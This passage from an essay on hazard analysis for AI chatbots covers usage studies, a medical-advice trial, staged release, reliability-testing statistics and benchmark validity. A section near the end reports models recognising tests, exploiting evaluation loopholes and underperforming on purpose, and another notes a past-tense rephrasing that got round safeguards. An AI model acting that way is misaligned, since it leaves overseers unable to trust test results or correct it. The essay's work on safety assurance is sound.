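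The woman's risk of bleeding is the same whichever row of the table applies. Suppose a million people a week would ask the chatbot about their medicines and 1 answer in 200 is dangerous, which makes 5,000 dangerous answers a week. If the exclusion in the terms deters 2% of them from asking, 4,900 dangerous answers remain. If the provider then adds a filter that sends 90% of the remaining questions to a pharmacist, about 490 remain, though the filter would also inconvenience people with harmless questions. These figures are invented, but the terms reduce the danger only as far as people read and obey them.

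An exclusion is still useful to an analyst as a record of what the provider foresaw. A provider that forbids medical use has recognised that people may try it, so each exclusion can go on the list of foreseeable misuses. The analyst can then ask who would ignore it, what the chatbot would do and who could get hurt. It would be wrong to use the same clause to leave medical questions out of the analysis.

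An exclusion can also become a specified function if the provider builds it into the product. "The chatbot gives no advice on medicines" is definite enough for a HAZOP. Using the guideword "part of", the team might consider a chatbot that refuses the woman's first question but answers when she rephrases it. Using "as well as", they might consider one that gives her a recipe and adds a herbal supplement that interacts with her blood thinner. The team could propose controls for both and test them before release.

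The provider would still have to think of medicines before it could exclude them. It could try to avoid this by declaring a short list of permitted uses and excluding everything else. That works for a tool that accepts only a few kinds of input. A chatbot like the pharmacy's would need a control to recognise questions outside the list, and that control would probably be another learned component. It would be most likely to miss questions that resemble permitted ones, such as a request for a recipe from somebody whose medicine makes certain foods dangerous.

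## Whether studying users can reveal the purpose

Some providers name no use for their product, and others name one that their customers ignore. In the first case, the ISO/IEC guide relies on how people generally use the product. Chatbot use is unusually easy to study because the provider's servers keep a record of most conversations, while a syringe pump's manufacturer has no comparable record.

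### What people ask chatbots to do

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, took a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans, beginning in May 2024, and classified one message from each. All but one of the seven researchers had a post at OpenAI. The main topics changed considerably within a year:

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
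|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | About 29% | About 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Images and other media | 2% | Just over 7% |
| Technical help, such as programming | 12% | About 5% |

Work accounted for 47% of messages in June 2024 but only 27% in June 2025.

Anthropic publishes similar figures for its Claude models in its Economic Index. In the June 2026 edition, the latest as of mid-November, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. The most common of more than 30 categories were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Use is just as varied within a single country. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (2026) reports from the same data that the most common request in Uruguay was for help with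 homework, at 7.7% of conversations.

Neither company's figures show a single purpose, and most of the categories are too broad for a hazard analysis. If a woman on a blood thinner asked ChatGPT about ibuprofen, Chatterji and colleagues' classifier would probably put her question under "health, fitness, beauty or self-care", a category whose examples include a question about how to do one's eyebrows.

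Some of the detailed usage data is more useful. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people also ask more medical questions. If the pharmacy's chatbot follows the same pattern, the pharmacy needs a pharmacist on duty on Sundays, because the chatbot's main control is to pass difficult questions to one.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

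Software removed personal details from the ChatGPT messages. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then classified each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages for context. The researchers saw only the resulting labels, not the messages. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar method, in which Claude answers a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts.

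To check the labels, Chatterji and colleagues had people classify 149 messages from a public collection. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On broad topics, kappa averaged 0.47 between two people and was 0.56 between the model and the people's most common answer. The model's figure may be higher partly because the most common answer is steadier than one person's. The model also used the "self-expression" label, which covers personal worries, less often than people did.

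The people missing from the sample are a bigger problem for hazard analysis. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who said they were under 18, were not logged in or had opted out of training, as well as business accounts, deleted conversations and banned accounts. They had good reasons, mostly privacy. But children are among the most vulnerable users, much of the deliberate misuse would come from banned accounts, and a hospital would normally have a business account.

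Privacy rules can also hide small groups with dangerous jobs. When the researchers compared use across occupations, they could see results only for groups of at least 100 users. They give the example of 99 anaesthetists, whose results would appear only within a broader category such as medical professionals.

### Why small shares matter

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

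Ranking uses by frequency alone would put these conversations near the bottom, but a hazard analysis also considers severity, so it would rank them near the top, far above the much more common task of editing emails.

OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a lot for rare events. As an example with invented error rates, suppose that 1.2 million users have such conversations in a given week, and that a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 other users. It would flag 960,000 people correctly and about 800,000 wrongly, for a total almost 50% above the true number. But even if OpenAI's estimate were three times too high, 400,000 people a week would be affected.

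OpenAI could count these conversations only because it had defined what to look for. The 24 categories in the ChatGPT study include none for suicide. The classifier would probably give a suicidal message the same label, "relationships and personal reflection", as a question about how to celebrate a tenth wedding anniversary. Analysts therefore need a list of losses before they study usage data, or they may count a dangerous use without noticing that it is dangerous.

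### The Oxford trial of medical advice

Usage records also reveal little about whether people make good decisions with a chatbot's help. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the quality of such decisions in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

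| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses it | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

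The control group did no better or worse than the people with a chatbot at choosing a course of action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The table shows two points where information was lost. The models named a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, and participants often left that condition out of their final answers.

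Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only some of the important facts, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

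Participants also struggled to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and about a third of these were correct. The conditions in participants' final answers were correct only slightly more often.

Two cheaper tests failed to predict these results. On multiple-choice medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored over 80% where participants using them scored under 20%. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

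Testing a model without its users can therefore show that it has medical knowledge, but not that a patient will benefit from that knowledge. The trial suggests that omissions like the pharmacy patient's unmentioned blood thinner are common, so a hazard analysis should treat them as part of normal use.

The trial's percentages are not failure rates for current chatbots, because the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and newer models may be better at asking for missing facts. The participants were also healthy people working from a written description. Somebody with a terrible headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to type much. But a developer could not assume from better exam results that a newer model had solved the problem. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any release for patient care.

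### Finding uses before release

Developers can learn about likely uses before release by interviewing people, running field trials and listing foreseeable misuses.

Interviews help analysts identify the users, their surroundings and the losses they care about. They can also include people who will never use the product. The choice of participants matters. The text-to-image study, for example, consulted artists and developers but overlooked the people shown in the images. Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users has a similar problem, since only 12% of respondents were women and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics.

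**Field trials** show what people do when they have the system at work. A hospital could run one to measure how many faulty discharge summaries its doctors correct, then use the result as a frequency in the hazard analysis. The earlier example used an invented figure for this. The trial works only if the doctors use the output. The Dutch hospital that ran its sepsis model in the background protected patients from the model's errors, but could not learn whether doctors would ignore the alarms.

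**Misuse listing** is a systematic search for reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) gives recommendations for doing this within the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It divides the work between the framework's "Map" function, in which a developer identifies risks in context, and its "Manage" function, in which the developer decides what to do about them. The paper cites guidance on "abuse cases" for web applications, which describe how somebody could use a feature to cause harm, as an example of the desired level of detail.

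For the pharmacy's chatbot, analysts could go through the features one by one. The entries below are illustrative.

| Feature | Unintended use | Possible harm | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the patient's dispensing record | A violent partner picks up the patient's phone | The partner learns that she takes contraceptives | The app asks for a PIN before it shows the record |
| Answers questions about doses | A parent asks about a feverish child | The child gets an adult dose | The app asks who will take the medicine and how old they are |
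| Answers questions about side effects | Somebody planning suicide looks for dangerous medicines | The person takes an overdose | The app withholds the information and offers a crisis line |
| Passes questions to a pharmacist | Customers use it to ask about opening hours | An urgent question waits in the queue | The app answers routine questions itself |

Each row gives the hazard analysis a user, a context and a harm. The pharmacy's chatbot has a limited number of features, which limits the length of the list. A general-purpose chatbot answers whatever people type, so its features don't limit the list in the same way. Analysts could still list misuses, but they would have to rely much more on imagination and records of earlier misuse.

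### What observed use cannot settle

Usage records exist only after people have used the product. ChatGPT had been public for almost three years when OpenAI published its estimate of suicidal conversations. The company was already testing how its models responded to suicide and self-harm, so the records mainly showed the scale of a hazard it already knew about.

Records of deliberate misuse have the same limitation. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes a 154-page report on cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and weapons development. These cases are good material for a list of misuses because analysts don't have to imagine them, but in each case somebody had already tried to cause harm.

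Observed use also changes quickly. The share of ChatGPT messages about images and other media rose sharply in April 2025, after OpenAI released a new image generator, and stayed higher afterwards. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. An analyst who inferred Claude's purpose from the November figures would have overestimated its use by students in February.

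Some of these changes happen because people move to products that the studies do not cover. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help may have declined in ChatGPT because programmers had started using coding agents and other software built on the models. Agents also leave a different kind of record. In Anthropic's June data, a typical chat that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of conversation, while a typical session with its coding agent had a single human prompt. An analyst studying the agent's session would mostly need to examine what the agent did, not what the person asked for.

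The most basic objection is that common uses are not necessarily safe. If many families used a hospital syringe pump at home, the manufacturer would have to consider home use in its hazard analysis, but the pump would be no safer there. Observing use can identify the users and setting that a hazard analysis needs, but not the correct value of a function, such as a flow rate of 5 millilitres an hour.

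User ratings do not fill that gap. In a sample of rated ChatGPT messages, 86% of the ratings were a thumbs-up. The woman on a blood thinner might well have given a thumbs-up to the answer that approved her ibuprofen. Experts are better judges, but they do not always agree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to assess responses to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

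### Staged release and monitoring

A developer can reduce the problem of late evidence by releasing a product to a small group, watching what happens and admitting more people gradually. If it starts with 10,000 users and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning each week, it would see about 15 such people in the first week. Those cases would be enough to show that the hazard is real and to improve the product's responses before hundreds of millions of people use it.

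Monitoring can also improve later releases. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models in September 2025, because it said they applied safety guidelines more consistently. The following month, the company estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It also added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for future models. The estimate relies on OpenAI's own measurements and definitions, but the added test shows how a developer can use observed behavior to decide what to test before the next release.

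Staged release is much less effective for rare hazards. A hazard that affects 1 user in 10 million each week would affect 80 people a week among 800 million users. In a four-week trial with 10,000 users, the chance of seeing it even once would be about 1 in 250. For a hazard that could kill thousands of people, waiting for the first case would be unacceptable anyway.

Early users may also differ from later ones. Among active ChatGPT users whose names suggested a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in the months after launch, but only 48% did by June 2025. People also sent more messages the longer they had used ChatGPT, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute partly to users slowly finding new uses for it. A short trial would miss uses that people take months to discover and harms that develop slowly, such as emotional reliance.

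Some harms never appear in a provider's records. The log of the conversation about ibuprofen might end with the woman thanking the chatbot. The provider would learn about the bleed only if she, her doctor or her pharmacist reported it, and they might not connect it with the chatbot.

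## Whether testing can cover uses that nobody named

A developer that can't learn every use from its records could test the model on enough inputs to cover the uses nobody named. If the model then failed rarely enough, perhaps nobody would need to say what it was for. Engineers have estimated the reliability of ordinary software by random testing for decades, so they understand the method's limits well.

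### Testing against an operational profile

An operational profile is the set of uses a system meets in service, with the proportion of use that each accounts for. John Musa, a software engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, helped make it a standard tool of reliability testing. Testers list the uses, estimate how common each is, and draw test inputs at random in those proportions. They judge each result as a pass or a failure and use the failure rate in the test to estimate the failure rate in service.

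Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the estimate holds only if the test inputs are statistically representative of real use. They add that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

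The overall failure rate depends on the environment because it is a sum over all the uses:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of each use × failure rate in that use)

Suppose people use a chatbot only to edit emails and to ask about combining medicines, and it fails on 0.01% of the email requests and 10% of the medicine questions. These figures are invented.

| | Medicines are 0.1% of traffic | Medicines are 1% of traffic |
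|---|---|---|
| Failures in editing, as a share of all requests | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Failures on medicines, as a share of all requests | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Overall failure rate | About 0.02% | About 0.11% |

The overall rate rises more than fivefold although the model is unchanged. A shift like this is realistic, since the mix of ChatGPT conversations changed a lot within a year.

The overall rate also doesn't reflect severity. In the first column, half of the failures are clumsy emails and half are dangerous advice, but both count equally in the sum. Somebody has to know what the uses are to separate them.

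### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all N trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time, testers solve:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

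p ≈ 3 ÷ N

After N trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ N. The 3,000 encounters for the pedestrian detector come from this rule. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

That result would apply to the chatbot's traffic as a whole. If questions about medicines make up 0.1% of the traffic, 3 million random trials include about 3,000 of them, which supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 for that use. The testers would need a thousand times as many random trials, or 3 billion, to support a limit of 1 in a million for medicines.

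Testers who knew that medicines mattered could instead run 3 million questions about medicines only. Naming a use therefore cuts the number of questions they need by a factor of a thousand, but they can't make that cut for a use they haven't thought of.

Random trials may not include a rare use, just as a small staged release would probably miss a rare hazard. If a use makes up 1 request in 10 million, 3 million random trials have a 74% chance of including no example of it.

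Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) applied the same simple model to software such as flight controls. If the software is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

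Repairing faults as they appear has diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from the testing of a command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the software less.

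A medicines chatbot doesn't need to be as reliable as a flight control system, and it is easier to run on many test inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that even their reliability target was feasible for a system that gets one input a month, if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. A developer can run many copies of a chatbot at once, so generating 3 million answers isn't the hard part of testing it.

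Somebody also has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes much longer than running the program. A pharmacist who spent a minute on each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 30 working years, to judge 3 million. A second model could judge them instead, but if it missed half of the dangerous answers, the limit would double to 6 ÷ N. If it had learned the same falsehood about a drug as the chatbot, it would pass every answer containing it, however many trials the developer ran.

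### Assumptions that fail for language models

The calculation assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong. Butler and Finelli could assume this because they judged software against its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise require a correct "test oracle", which is whatever decides if a result passes. For a summary of hospital notes, the oracle depends on whether the reader is a doctor or the patient. Random sampling can include a use that nobody named, but the testers still have to work out what the person wanted before they can score the answer.

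This seems to me the most serious problem with using testing in place of a stated use, because more trials don't help.

Testers can use a behaviour specification to decide whether a system meets some requirements, such as an agent's spending limit, but usually not to decide whether an answer is good.

The failure rate also has to stay constant, but it can change when users find new uses or developers retrain the model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the software. Testers can regain their confidence only by running the repaired version for a long time without a failure. Retraining can change a language model's behaviour in every use at once, so in principle testers have to start counting failure-free trials from zero again.

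The test prompts may also not be independent. If testers make 3,000 prompts by putting different names and drugs into 100 templates, the model may respond similarly to all the prompts from one template. The effective number of trials would then be closer to 100 than 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be nearly 3% rather than 0.1%.

Finally, attackers don't choose their inputs at random. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers got round safeguards just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Such requests might be so rare in ordinary use that they hardly affect the measured failure rate, but attackers who learn of the trick could use it every time.

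### What benchmarks measure

Few tests of language models are random samples from an operational profile. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark has "construct validity" if its scores are good evidence about the ability its developers set out to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items. Even for a perfect benchmark score, the 3 ÷ N rule applies only if the items were randomly sampled from a defined set of tasks.

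The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. A hospital could be misled in the same way if it tested a model on exam questions about doses and the examiners had chosen round numbers for the patients' weights.

The review covers papers published up to 2024 and excludes tests that companies release without peer review, so its percentages may not describe the tests developers now run before a release. The review is not wholly negative, since its reviewers consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for testing school mathematics. They are more doubtful that a high score shows logical reasoning in general. The claim about school mathematics is better supported because it is limited to specified tasks.

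### Equal scores and different behaviour

Even a valid test may not distinguish between two models that will behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed this with models for tasks such as medical imaging and language processing. They trained the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed that sets its starting values. The versions scored equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data, but differed on harder "stress tests".

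A training process is underspecified when the data allow many solutions and nothing in the process selects the right one, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10. For example, two pedestrian detectors might score equally in daylight even though one has learned the shape of a body and the other relies partly on shadows. Only the second would get worse at night.

Underspecification differs from a fault in the data that every version would learn. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining on the same images would probably reproduce that fault, so testers who had found it would know to expect it. With underspecification, a hospital could test one version thoroughly, install a retrained version with the same score and get different behaviour on its wards.

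Their remedy is to state what the model should do and then design stress tests to check whether it does. Testers can compare results between groups of people, change the conditions, or alter one detail of an input and see whether the output changes as it should. For the pharmacy's chatbot, they might change only the patient's age in a question about a dose. But somebody first has to say that age matters, so the test still depends on a stated use.

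The experiments are old and used single-task models, but more recent evidence also suggests that models with equal scores can behave differently. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar. The researchers changed the training on purpose, so this is not strictly underspecification, but it does show that a developer could make a chatbot friendlier and more dangerous without seeing any change in its benchmark scores.

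### Models that recognise a test

These calculations all assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in service. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Models have also underperformed on purpose in experiments. Bengio and colleagues caution that some behaviour seen in experiments may not carry over to real use, but conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

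If a model often recognised that it was being tested, the test statistics would be invalid, though occasional recognition would matter little. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 3,000 clean trials, only 30 would give evidence of its behaviour in service, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 10% instead of 0.1%. The testers would not know this unless they could measure how often the model recognised a test.

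Drawing test inputs from real conversations should help, since they look like real use and better represent the operational profile. Realistic tests are harder to build for an agent, because a simulated hospital or bank has to respond plausibly to whatever the agent does, and any odd response may reveal that it is being tested.

### What testing can establish

Testers need far less evidence to refute a claim than to support one. Suppose the pharmacy claims that its chatbot gives a dangerous answer at most once in 1,000 questions, and a pharmacist finds two dangerous answers in a random sample of 200. If the claim were true, the chance of finding two or more would be less than 2%. Those 200 answers would put the claim in serious doubt, whereas supporting it would take about 3,000 answers with no dangerous ones among them.

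Testing can also find hazards that nobody expected. A random sample of 3,000 real conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given use that makes up 0.1% of traffic, even if nobody has named that use. Red teams, groups who look for a system's weaknesses, can search for rarer problems because they adapt their inputs to what they find. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. The results depend on who is on the team, what access they have and how long they try.

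For a narrow use, testing can support a positive claim as well. The hospital could draw 3,000 discharge summaries at random from its own wards and have doctors compare each with the original notes. If they found no serious omissions, the hospital could claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries contain one, for that version of the model and that kind of patient. This is possible because the doctors know what a correct summary is and the hospital knows where the inputs come from.

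By the same calculation, a single failure raises the requirement from about 3,000 trials to about 4,700, provided the hospital had planned for the larger number and did not change the model. If the developer changed the model to fix the omission, the doctors would have to start the trials again. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the number of trials becomes "astronomical" if any of them fails, which is too pessimistic for a target this modest.

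### What Bloomfield and Rushby require besides testing

On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is weak assurance and 1 in a million is modest. Aircraft need a rate of about 1 in a billion per hour, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree that nobody can show this by testing alone. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, they put the chance that it will run for as long again without failing at only about 50%.

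Engineers can predict further ahead for aircraft because they have evidence besides the tests. They analyse the hazards, derive requirements, and check that the design meets the requirements and that the finished system matches the design. They also check that any extra parts do no harm. They present this evidence in an assurance case, a broader form of safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if this work makes the engineers 95% confident that the system contains no faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction covering about ten times the length of the test. A manufacturer could test for 10,000 hours to justify the first 100,000 hours of service, then use that experience to justify the next period.

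Developers of language models can't claim this tenfold gain, because the models are too opaque for anybody to be 95% confident that they have no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely on the simpler guard systems described earlier. In one of their examples, a conventional navigation system keeps an AI-controlled aircraft inside a permitted area by overriding the AI if it starts to steer the aircraft out.

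A guard of this kind, like a spending limit on an agent's account, also covers uses that nobody named. It works whether the AI is surveying crops or looking for a lost hiker. But the advice itself harms the woman who asks whether she can take ibuprofen, and a guard could catch the mistake only if it had the information that she takes a blood thinner.

They also recommend watching for early signs of trouble, which they call safety performance indicators. If a self-driving car were required to stay a metre away from pedestrians, engineers could count the times it came closer without waiting for a collision. The pharmacy could count how often its chatbot answers without first checking what else the patient takes. Such lapses should be much more common than serious bleeds, so a few hundred conversations might reveal a problem that would take years to appear in injury reports.

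Hazard analysis is still needed, because somebody has to decide what the guards and indicators should detect. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that HAZOP teams may need new guidewords for AI, such as "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive". A team could apply "is a lie" to almost any output without knowing how the system will be used, but it would need to know that to judge how much harm the lie could do.

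### Assurance across many uses

Bengio and colleagues, who survey much more research, reach a similar view of testing. They say computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. They also consider it very difficult to design tests that cover every way a general-purpose model could fail, because its uses are so diverse. Developers and regulators struggle even to keep track of a single model's applications.

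They recommend no particular policy, but describe several measures that developers can add to tests, including field trials, staged release and defence in depth. Defence in depth puts several independent safeguards around the model, so that one can stop a harm that another misses. All of these measures can reduce harm from uses that nobody foresaw, but none gives a failure rate for those uses.

Like McDermid and colleagues, they warn about faults that many applications share. They add that fixing a model after release is difficult because changes disrupt the organisations that depend on it. Developers therefore have good reason to test as broadly as they can before release, even though they cannot test every use.
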